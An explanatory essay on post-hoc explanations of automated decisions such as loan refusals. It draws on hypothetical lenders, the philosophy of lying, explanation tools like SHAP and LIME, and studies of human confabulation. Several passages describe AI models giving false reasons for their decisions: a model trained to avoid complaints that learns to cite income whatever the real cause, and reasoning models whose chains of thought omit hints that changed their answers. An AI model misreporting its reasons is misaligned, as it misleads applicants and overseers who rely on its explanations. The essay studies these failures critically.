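# Whether an after-the-fact explanation of an AI decision can be told from a lie, and why explanations must be available to find out

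## Explanations given after an automated decision

Lenders, employers, hospitals and public offices increasingly use software to make, or help make, decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a place near the front of the queue for a kidney. People who lose out usually want to know why, and in some fields the law requires the decision-maker to answer. The answer is often a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the reasons for a decision, produced afterwards by a process other than the one that made it. The rule that made the decision, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it from past cases, is the decision function. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. An unfaithful one may sound just as plausible, and the person who receives it seldom has any other information about how the decision was made.

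Financial regulators already worry about whether AI decisions can be explained. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements calls explainability essential for accountability and consumer trust, but admits that complex models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are often hard to explain.

### Four lenders and one letter

Ana is 62, earns 28,000 a year and owes 10,000. She applies for a loan, and the lender refuses her with a one-line reason: "your income is below 30,000". This is true, but Ana will also conclude that the lender refused her because of her income, and that she would have got the loan if she earned 30,000. Whether she is right depends on which of four lenders wrote to her.

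Lender A refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 and looks at nothing else. Its letter is faithful.

Lenders B, C and D share a different rule. They refuse anyone aged 60 or over and anyone with an income below 20,000. Ana's income is high enough under that rule, so her age decided the outcome. She would have got the loan at 59, but at 62 she would be refused even with an income of 100,000.

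The staff at lender B know this and hide it. Lender C's staff rely on an explanation tool whose builders fitted it to the lender's past decisions without the age column. Most of C's older applicants live on pensions of less than 30,000 and most of its younger ones earn more, so refusals are concentrated among low incomes and the tool puts the dividing line at 30,000. C's staff pass this explanation on in good faith. Lender D gives Ana's application and the word "refused" to a language model, software that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and instructs it to give a short reason. The model gives low income because that is a likely-sounding reason for refusing a loan, and nobody at D checks it.

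| Lender | What decided Ana's case | Where the reason in the letter came from | True of the decision? | Did the lender believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income below 30,000 | The rule itself | Yes | Yes |
| B | Age of 60 or over | Staff who wanted to hide the rule | No | No |
| C | Age of 60 or over | A tool fitted without the age column | No | Yes |
| D | Age of 60 or over | A language model's guess | No | Nobody considered it |

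The last two columns of the table cover separate questions, since C's staff are wrong about the decision but sincere. The one sentence B wrote is true, so whether B lied depends on what counts as a lie.

The kind of explainer differs between lenders. At A and B, the institution explains the decision through its staff. At C, the explainer is in effect a software tool. At D, it is a language model, which here describes a rule that it never ran; in a close variant, the same model makes the decision and then explains it in its own words. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) surveyed the laws on explanation in *Truthful AI* and found that explanations usually came from external tools or the humans in charge, not from the AI system. Fluent language models have since made D's method easy to use.

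Some researchers set out to build D's kind of explainer. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) quotes a proposal for "AI rationalization", based on the observation that people under pressure make up plausible accounts of their own behaviour on the spot, and that listeners accept these as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) is more cautious about such generated rationales, warning that the component that writes the text can invent things and that a system's ability to produce a reason does not guarantee that the reason is accurate.

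### How the methods work

Feature attribution divides the responsibility for one output among the inputs. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which measures what each player adds to a joint result. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate it with a 20-dollar taxi ride shared by Alice and Bob. If Alice calls first, the fare is 10 dollars and Bob adds another 10; if Bob calls first, it is 15 and Alice adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice accounts for 7.50 and Bob for 12.50. With a loan, the inputs take the place of the passengers. Suppose two lenders refuse Ana, and a user compares her with a 40-year-old who earns 40,000, has the same debt and gets the loan. The user swaps in Ana's details one at a time, in every order. At lender A, the decision changes to a refusal when her income goes in, so the whole change is attributed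 to income. At lender B, it changes when her age goes in, and income scores zero. An honest user with the real rule and all the input data would therefore expose a false explanation from B. But the result depends on the comparison, because if the user compares Ana with a 65-year-old, whom B also refuses, her age scores zero too.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes SHAP, which produces such scores, as a way for lenders to identify the factors behind an individual refusal. However, the faithfulness of importance scores varies with the task and the model, according to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

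A surrogate model is a simple stand-in for a complicated one. LIME, a popular tool of this type, takes a single decision, tries small variations on the case, records the original model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. The formula's weights, such as those for income and debt, are the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that such a formula holds only for the applicant in question. The weights that account for one borrower's refusal will not fit the next, because a straight line can match a curve only near one point. Other surrogates cover the whole model at once. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, mention decision trees that researchers extract from neural networks, usually with some loss of fidelity. Lender C's tool is also a surrogate. It does well by the usual measure, since a cutoff at 30,000 reproduces most of C's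 past decisions, but it gives the wrong reason for them.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "had your income been 30,000, you would have received the loan". It gives the applicant a goal without describing how the model works. That example is true if it comes from lender A but false from the other three, whose true explanation would begin "had you been under 60". Even a true counterfactual can mislead. Suppose a fifth lender refuses only people who are 60 or over and have an income below 30,000. Either change would have saved Ana's application, so this lender could truthfully mention her income and omit her age.

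These methods all work from the outside, on a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is a model small enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours such models, argues that a fully faithful explanation of a black box (a model whose workings its users cannot follow) would have to equal the black box itself, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports her argument and the harsher charge that post-hoc explanations are "fool's gold". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more measured, arguing that post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training aims at good predictions and does nothing to tie them to variables a person could understand.

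Oh replies that an approximation can still give real understanding, provided its users admit that it is one and test it. That seems right for the cases Oh has in mind, which are scientific models open to inspection. But Oh explicitly excludes proprietary systems, and a lender's scoring rule is usually proprietary. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where they work but doubt that they will always be adequate for text or images. A readable model also helps only those who get to read it. Lender B's rule fits on one line, but Ana has never seen it. Besold and Uckelman count deliberate secrecy as a separate cause of opacity from complexity and the reader's lack of technical skill. They expect explanation tools to help with complexity and lack of skill but call secrecy hard to solve.

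### Producing a decision and justifying it

Suppose Ana finds out about lender B's age rule and complains. The manager answers that people who earn 28,000 and have debts are poor risks, so the refusal was sound anyway. The refusal may have been sound, but the manager still hasn't told her why the lender refused her.

In the 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, the philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason for an action from acting for that reason. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, and yet "this reason not be the reason why he did it". Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out Davidson's theory of the difference. A reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. When someone acts for that reason, the attitude and the belief cause the action.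 Davidson's main argument is that nobody has a better account of the word "because" in such explanations. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, his view became dominant, but *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, maintains that the argument fails. Even if it does, any rival theory still has to account for the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

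A lending rule has no attitudes or beliefs, so the theory does not carry over whole. The gap does. Raise Ana's income to 50,000 and lender B still refuses her; her income was available as a reason and did no work. (Davidson's vocabulary can confuse here. He calls an explanation by the agent's real reason a "rationalization", whereas in writing about AI a rationalisation is nearly the reverse: a reason that someone finds afterwards, which would justify the decision but did not produce it.)

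Evans and colleagues make a matching distinction for AI systems that make statements. A process explanation describes how the system came to believe a statement, for instance by finding it on Wikipedia. A rationalising explanation shows why the statement is rational to believe, using evidence, an argument or a proof. Giving a rationalising explanation is legitimate. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and later proves it doesn't have to explain how the guess came about. But a rationalising explanation misleads when the audience takes it for a process explanation, as nearly anyone would with a letter that answers the question "why did you refuse me?".

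In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that people may tune explanation software, deliberately or not, until it gives misleading but plausible explanations. He points to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. To guard against misleading explanations, American credit law requires that the reasons in a refusal letter relate to factors the lender actually scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that without such a rule, a creditor could do what lender B did and cite something innocuous when a protected characteristic had decided the case.

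Babic and colleagues would give up on producing the reasons that led an AI system to its decision. They call the considerations that move someone to act motivating reasons, and the considerations that count in favour of the act normative reasons. Their example is John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, since he puts other people at risk when his own doctor could have run the test. On this view, tools like SHAP and LIME appear to offer motivating reasons but cannot provide them. People can fairly demand a justification instead, meaning normative reasons, which humans work out, for the decision or for the process and the pattern of outcomes behind it. Similarly, an appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not examine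 his private motives.

This is attractive for the kidney queue, because a patient near the bottom has more use for a defence of the ranking than for a table of weights. In Ana's case it requires too little of the lender, because lender B can give the same respectable normative reason as lender A, that low income makes repayment less likely. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, and a concealed age bar looks more like a bribe than like a judge's private leanings. They could answer that a justification must also cover outcomes, so a lender with no new borrowers over 60 would have to defend that fact. That is true, but Ana has only her own letter, and someone would first have to see the lender's other decisions to notice the pattern.

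Besold and Uckelman come at the matter from the reader's side. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for a refusal, they write, but it explains nothing to the applicant. A practical explanation has to be relevant to the purpose of the question and has to let the hearer act in a more informed way. It need not be true, only at least approximately so; successive models of the atom explained a great deal before better ones replaced them, and a doctor may leave out detail that would merely frighten a patient. From this they derive four criteria for an explanation from an AI system:

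- communicative effectiveness: the user understands it and can act on it;
- accuracy sufficiency: it is accurate enough for the context and the user;
- truth sufficiency: it is truthful enough, though perhaps not perfectly truthful;
- epistemic satisfaction: the user feels that the search for an explanation is over.

Ana's letter does well on most of this, whoever sent it. She understands it, it tells her to find another 2,000 a year, and she may well stop asking. But if lender B sent it, she will find the 2,000, apply again and get a second refusal. Whether the letter is an adequate explanation therefore depends on truth sufficiency, or how much truth an explanation needs. Besold and Uckelman call this a question of great importance but set it aside. They also leave open what the explanation has to be true about. B's letter is true about Ana and roughly true about B's rule, which does contain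 an income limit, and is false only about what decided her case. Besold and Uckelman note in a footnote that people generally refuse to count post-hoc rationalisations as adequate explanations, but a reader can apply that standard only if she can recognise a rationalisation.

Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can produce false justifications, but they would still require justifications for some sensitive decisions, because a justification gives other people something to examine. Two claims here need separate tests. The first is that an honest account and a rationalisation can look identical, so Ana may be unable to tell from her letter which lender wrote it. The second is that misleading explanations come to light only where people have a right to explanations, whether or not the decision-maker is willing to give them.

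## When a false explanation is a lie

Lender B's staff knew that Ana's age had decided her case, but they wrote to her about her income. Most people would call that a lie, although the sentence they sent her was true and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can lie with a true sentence.

### The traditional definition

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that lying means telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it.

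A liar therefore has to make a statement. A lender that gives no reason conceals its rule but does not lie. Silence counts as a statement only when it stands for an answer. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a "no", and he was convicted of perjury. If a refusal form had a box for each possible reason, leaving the "age" box blank could likewise amount to denying that age mattered.

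The liar must also believe that the statement is false, but it can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. Suppose a colleague at lender B had replaced the age rule with lender A's income limit that morning, and the staff who wrote to Ana hadn't heard. Their letter would be faithful, but they would still have lied. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, add that a lie has to be false, so on their view the staff only tried to lie. On either view, knowing whether an explanation is true isn't enough to tell whether the person who gave it was honest.

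A lie must be addressed to someone, though this can be a general audience, such as everyone who gets a standard letter. Finally, the liar must intend the audience to believe the statement, but it is still a lie if Ana sees through it.

Critics of the intent requirement cite bald-faced lies. For example, a frightened witness gives false evidence to protect himself from a violent defendant, without wanting or expecting anyone to believe it. Many philosophers think he is still lying. Lender B's manager could be in a similar position if he knew that Ana had a copy of the age rule and repeated the income story only because the file needed a reason. *Lying and Deception* considers a possible compromise in which some lies involve no intent to deceive, but the traditional definition might still capture the lies that philosophers mainly care about. Deceptive lies are the ones that matter to Ana, because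 a bald-faced lie leaves her with no false belief.

The more important dispute for explanations is whether misleading someone with the truth is lying. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call her answer a palter, a true statement made to deceive, and on the traditional definition it is not a lie. A minority disagree, including Jörg Meibauer, who counts a true statement as a lie if it implies something the speaker believes to be false.

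Taken alone, lender B's statement "your income is below 30,000" is paltering, like Mary's answer. But B gave it as the reason for a refusal, so it is short for "we refused you because your income is below 30,000", which B's staff believed to be false. Paul Faulkner's account of lying supports this reading, because he holds that an implication can be so clear that the speaker counts as having told it to the listener. On this reading B lied, even by the traditional definition. B could have avoided lying by writing "we note that your income is below 30,000". The distinction affects how much blame B deserves, but it makes almost no difference to Ana, who would have drawn the same conclusion and looked for the same extra 2,000.

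### False reasons from people who are not lying

Someone can also give a false reason without knowing it is false, or without ever having considered whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter only needs to say something that others will accept.

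Evans and colleagues propose a standard for AI systems that does not depend on motive. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement qualifies depends on the information the system had, how well AI systems of the day understand the subject, and how much evidence people in the field expect. The same test works for statements by a lender's staff.

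| | What the speaker believes | What the speaker wants | What the speaker could have known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The stated reason is false | Ana to believe it | Usually knows the real reason already | B's staff write that income decided the case |
| Misleading truth | The sentence is true but suggests something false | Ana to draw the false conclusion | Usually knows the real reason already | B's staff merely remark on her income |
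| Bullshit | Nothing either way | A reason that will pass | Often the truth, by checking | D's staff send whatever the model wrote |
| Negligent falsehood | Anything, often that the reason is true | Anything | That the reason was too likely to be false | C's staff never test their tool |
| Rationalisation | The reason would justify the decision | To defend the decision | Often the real reason | B's manager argues that Ana was a poor risk anyway |
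| Confabulation | The reason is the real one | To answer honestly | Perhaps nothing, by looking inward | An underwriter refuses on a hunch and sincerely cites income |
| Self-deception | The reason is the real one, despite signs that it isn't | To keep a comfortable belief | The truth, by facing the evidence | A manager avoids the age figures and persuades himself that the rule is about income |

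The rows overlap because a rationalisation is honest if the manager presents it as a defence of the decision, but a lie if he presents it as the cause when he knows it wasn't.

Lender A's letter is faithful and sincere. Lender C's staff did not lie, since they believed their tool. Whether they were negligent depends on how easily they could have found the mistake. If they could run the lender's rule themselves, they could have found it just by changing Ana's age to 59, which would have turned the refusal into an approval. If they also knew that the tool's builders had left out the age column, it is hard to excuse them for not trying this.

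Lender D is a harder case because nobody there believed the income reason was false, so on the traditional definition nobody lied. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a broader view. Carson requires only that the speaker not believe the statement, and Seana Shiffrin says that people lie when they assert something without qualification while being agnostic about it. D's letter stated the reason without qualification, so on this view D lied. The broader view seems better suited to institutions, because otherwise a lender could avoid ever lying by keeping the people who write its letters from learning how it decides.

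### Two harder lenders

Lender E uses the same rule as B, but the rule is inside software that the staff can't read. A loan officer runs three respectable explanation tools on Ana's refusal. Two attribute the refusal to her age. The third, like C's, leaves out the age column and attributes it to her income. The officer sends Ana the third explanation because it looks best. He has no firm opinion about which tool is right and deliberately avoids forming one.

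*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) separates unintentional deception, caused by the limits of explanation methods and by human factors, from intentional deception through fabrication, concealment and manipulation. Between them is a grey area, graded by degrees of intent and action, in which people knowingly ignore or exploit the limits of their methods. Tekkesinoglu warns that this grey area makes it hard for auditors and regulators to tell strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method.

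Whether the officer lies depends partly on how he words the letter. If he writes "a standard tool attributes your refusal to your income", he is telling the truth but hiding two other results, which is a palter. If he writes "the reason was your income", he is asserting something that he doesn't believe and has evidence against. That is worse than what D did, and on Carson's and Shiffrin's accounts it is a lie. He differs from C's honest staff because he threw away the two other results, which Ana will never see.

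Lender F uses a points system in which applicants start with 60 points and need 50 to get a loan. Ana loses 35 for her age and 5 for her income, which leaves her with 20. F writes that her income lowered her score. That is true, and F's staff believe it, so it isn't a lie. But F would have been lying if it had called income "the main reason", because she would still have been refused with full marks for income, which would have given her 25 points, whereas without the age penalty she would have had 55 and got the loan.

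*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) measures this kind of distortion by comparing the importance scores in an explanation with those in a trusted reference explanation. Its "explanation fidelity" is one minus the distance between the two sets of scores, divided by the size of the reference set. Here the reference scores are 35 for age and 5 for income, and F's letter in effect gives 0 and 5. If distance means the sum of the absolute differences, and size the sum of the reference scores, fidelity is 1 − 35/40, or 0.125, where a perfect explanation would score 1. The figure would be the same if F's staff had honestly used a tool with no age column. Schneider and colleagues can call their low-scoring explanations deceptive because their set-up includes a deceiver, who has the reference explanation and alters it. In a real case, somebody would have to show separately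 that the explainer had done this.

They also distinguish between falsifying a decision and falsifying the reasons for it. In one of their examples, a bank employee who dislikes an applicant refuses the loan, then says that the AI model recommended the refusal and gives a made-up explanation to support this. The main lie is about who made the decision.

An explainer can mislead without lying. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes and their travel times, and asked them to choose one. Software agents then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants chose again. One agent gave a long explanation consisting only of true but uninformative remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another told a half-truth by comparing its route only with slower ones. Both changed people's choices more than 43%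 of the time. Flattery, which the researchers class as bullshit, changed 18% of choices, and talk about statistical formulas changed 15%. When an agent gave the same kind of bad recommendation with a plain table of travel times and no explanation, 10.7% of choices changed. The participants had nothing at stake on an imaginary drive, so these percentages can't be carried over to loans. But in the formal account of dishonesty that the researchers used, half-truths are the least culpable form and bullshit is second only to lying, and in this study the half-truths changed choices far more often than the bullshit did.

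### Who is lying when a machine writes the letter

People can lie through machines. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, someone who types false answers into a cash machine lies to the people at the bank. A lender should likewise be able to lie to a customer through a machine. If lender B's manager instructs a language model never to mention age, and it writes to Ana about her income instead, the lie is his even if he never reads the letter.

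A liar is harder to identify when knowledge is scattered around an organisation. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied even though she didn't. Suppose B's underwriters know about the age rule and its letter-writers don't. If the underwriters arranged this so that the letters would be wrong, they are lying through their colleagues. If nobody arranged it, Ana gets the same letter, but no individual is the liar. Evans and colleagues note that future networks of AI systems, with no clear boundaries between them, could produce falsehoods in a similar way.

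According to a familiar argument, the model itself can't lie. Lying requires believing that the statement is false and, on the traditional definition, intending to deceive, but a language model has no such belief or intention, only a procedure for producing likely text. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that models have beliefs and intentions of the relevant kind, or that lying doesn't require them.

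Evans and colleagues provide material for both replies. They take no firm position on belief, but suggest that the beliefs we ascribe to an AI system should predict what it does in situations it handles competently and correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Suppose that, in the variant of lender D where the model makes the decision as well as writing the letter, it refuses everyone over 60, answers correctly when staff ask what would happen if Ana were 59, and still writes that her income was the reason. It would be hard to predict the model's other behaviour without assuming it has the information that age decides, and the letter contradicts that information. The letter is therefore dishonest in the sense Evans and colleagues define, and close to an ordinary lie for philosophers who don't require an intention to deceive. In 2021, writing about models such as GPT-3,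 Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether real systems have beliefs of this sort, but they expected talk of such beliefs to become useful as systems improved.

Their other reply is to define lying differently for AI systems, as making a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Suppose lender D trains its model by rewarding letters that draw no complaints. Letters that give age as the reason draw many complaints and letters that give income draw few, so the model learns to give income whatever the real reason was. Evans and colleagues add a more exact test, which is to ask what would have changed the statement. The model would still have given income if debt had decided the case instead of age, but it would have given another reason if letters about income had started to draw many complaints. The letter is therefore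 a lie in their sense, whether or not the model believes anything. The off-the-shelf model that D actually used has had no such training, so its letter is at most a negligent falsehood.

Calling this a lie departs from normal usage, as Evans and colleagues admit. They also note that people with self-serving biases show a weaker version of the same pattern, and they don't want to call all of those people liars. A critic could say that D's trained model is more like the self-deceived manager than like a liar. That is fair if the word is meant to assign blame, since blame requires someone who knew better, and the most likely person is whoever chose the reward. But if the word is meant to protect applicants, what matters is the selection, because it results in applicants getting the same letters that a liar would have sent.

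Evans and colleagues would rather require an AI system's statements to be true, because they think it isn't enough to require that it say only what it believes. A developer could build a system so obscure that nobody can tell what it believes. And if training rewards both honesty and a profitable falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood, an outcome they call strategic delusion. To check whether an explanation is true, someone has to compare it with the decision function, and Ana has no way to do that.

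### Whether every reconstruction is a lie

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book about robots and planning software, mentions a much broader argument. When software explains a decision by building a simpler model of it afterwards, one could argue that the explanation is always a lie, because the system never used that model to decide. One could also call a very short explanation a lie by omission, since it may be short only because it relies on the listener's false beliefs. The book doesn't pursue either idea, and it reserves the word "lie" for information that the agent knows to be false.

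An explanation isn't a lie just because it was reconstructed after the fact. Suppose an outside analyst fits a simple model to lender A's past decisions and recovers the 30,000 limit exactly. Lender A never used the analyst's copy of its rule, but the explanation is correct, and Ana can rely on it. Other reconstructions, like lender C's, are wrong, but that doesn't make them lies either. A lender can still be faulted if it knows it has only a reconstruction and tells Ana "this is the rule we applied", because it has no grounds to believe that claim, even if the reconstruction turns out to be accurate. Leaving something out is not a statement, so on the traditional definition an omission can mislead but can't be a lie.

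Sreedharan and colleagues see a use for some lies, such as a simplified and partly untrue explanation when the full one would take too long. They cite user studies in which people were open to this if it was guaranteed to help the human and the machine as a team. That condition doesn't cover a lender's explanation to a rejected applicant, because the two are not working as a team.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make a weaker charge, that tools such as LIME and SHAP are "insincere-by-design". They say in a footnote that they don't mean to treat the software as a person. In their example, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was denied parole because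 he hadn't. The clerk doesn't sincerely believe that the diploma made the difference, and has only found a pattern that fits. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted equally well, and software without any knowledge of causes couldn't tell the two patterns apart.

The clerk doesn't believe the diploma story is false, so this is closer to bullshit than to lying. That label fits lender D and lender E's officer. It is less fair to C's staff, who sincerely believed a bad explanation. It also seems wrong for a tool whose builders say openly that it approximates. In that case, the insincerity begins with whoever removes the caveat before writing to the applicant. Nicholson Price's 2025 review in Jotwell extends the worry to chatbots, since anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but may have no good reason to trust the reply.

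Babic and Cohen also answer an objection from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, who argues that a bank may explain a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the data, whether or not it was the actual one. Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, makes a related argument that judges can often be sincere in the sense that matters if they believe the stated reason justifies the ruling. Babic and Cohen reply with a story about someone who rejects a man, saying it is because he is under six feet tall, and a month later is dating a man who is five foot eight. When challenged, the dater says that height is an acceptable reason to reject people, though it wasn't the reason in this case. Nobody would accept that as sincere. Lender B's manager could likewise believe that Ana's income is an acceptable reason to refuse her, even if it wasn't the actual reason. That is a good reason not to apply this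 standard to letters meant to explain why an applicant was refused.

In their 2026 paper with Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask for justifications instead of the reasons that produced the system's decision, which sounds much like Hadfield's position. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents the justification as the cause. The 2023 article already gives the clerk something honest to say: we don't know why the judge decided as she did, but the decision is defensible on several grounds, and a diploma might have helped. Lender D could truthfully send Ana a letter like that, but Lender B couldn't, because its staff know why they refused her.

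## Evidence that people and language models misreport their own reasons

Lender B's staff know why they refused Ana because they have a rule they can read. Many decision-makers have no such rule. An underwriter who relies on judgement has to work out what influenced him, and a language model that gives a reason after refusing an application generates it the same way as any other text. Psychologists have tested people's accounts of their own choices for decades, and since 2023 researchers have run similar tests on language models. Both people and models often give false reasons, even when they have nothing to hide, so a false explanation doesn't prove that anyone lied.

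### Stockings, detergent and swapped faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it. In another survey, 378 people who compared four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

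In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer across eight such cues, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, just as Ana's income was below 30,000.

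When asked directly, about a third of the students did say that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed the effect. For each cue, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number it had really influenced. The result ranged from 0%, where no students reported an influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many reported one as Nisbett and Wilson estimated.

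Their explanation is that people asked for a reason apply a general theory of what causes choices of that sort and name whatever fits, rather than looking inward and finding the reason. In one study that supports this especially well, students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with certain descriptive passages and some without. The passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but students who read them said that they had increased it. Students who hadn't seen the passages predicted almost the same effect that the readers reported, so the readers seem to have known no more about the effect than an outsider would have guessed.

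On this account, people get their reasons right when the real cause is also the obvious one. An underwriter who refuses a bankrupt applicant will probably report his reason correctly. If he refuses Ana because of her age without realising it, he will probably cite her income, and he will be equally confident both times.

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their error rates don't carry over to everyday life. They add that they were no better than their subjects at predicting which factors would matter. They concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to say that something else mattered more. Later critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the related studies used unsuitable statistical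 tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. This argument has some merit, since a shopper may know which pair she preferred and be wrong only about what caused the preference, but Ana's question is about the cause.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and still hadn't noticed 70% after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that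 only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality.

This effect, known as choice blindness, has held up in some later studies. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in a computerised version in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time, compared with 13% in the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found a weaker effect with ratings instead of choices. They had 88 people rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then asked them to explain three ratings that had been changed by three points. People missed about 41% of the changes, but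 when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3% of trials, so explaining a false rating had rarely made them believe it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are blind to the swaps at all. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. Participants objected on the spot to 56.4% of the swaps. After the researchers told them about the trick, they identified most of the rest, bringing the total to 92.1%. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front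 of them.

Those eight knew that their reasons were made up and were going along with what they took to be the task, so they were not confabulating. This doesn't prove that the participants in 2005 were doing the same, since Grassi and colleagues used no card trick and swapped more pictures, and people objected more as the experiment went on (only ten of the 41 objected to the first swap). But it weakens the case that people are unaware of their own choices. It also makes explanations harder to judge from the words alone, because a person who sincerely believes an invented reason can say the same thing as a person who is humouring the experimenter. It took a memory test and measurements of people's pupils to find signs of the difference.

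Inventing a reason afterwards can also be useful. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that much of people's behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain useful information that people can't put into words. By working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, people can turn some of that information into a form they can reason with. An experienced underwriter might learn from his own hunches in this way. That helps the underwriter, but Ana still doesn't find out why he refused her, and if his hunch was really about age, he now has a respectable-sounding justification for it.

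### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

An old experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, retold by Nisbett and Wilson, has almost the same design as the main test for language models. Maier gave people a spatial puzzle and then a hint that helped them solve it. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said they had used the hint. Some people got a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

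The modern version looks for the hint in the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint is very probably what changed it.
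4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The experimenter knows one real cause of the answer because she put it there. Nobody who reads Ana's letter has that advantage.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models hints such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

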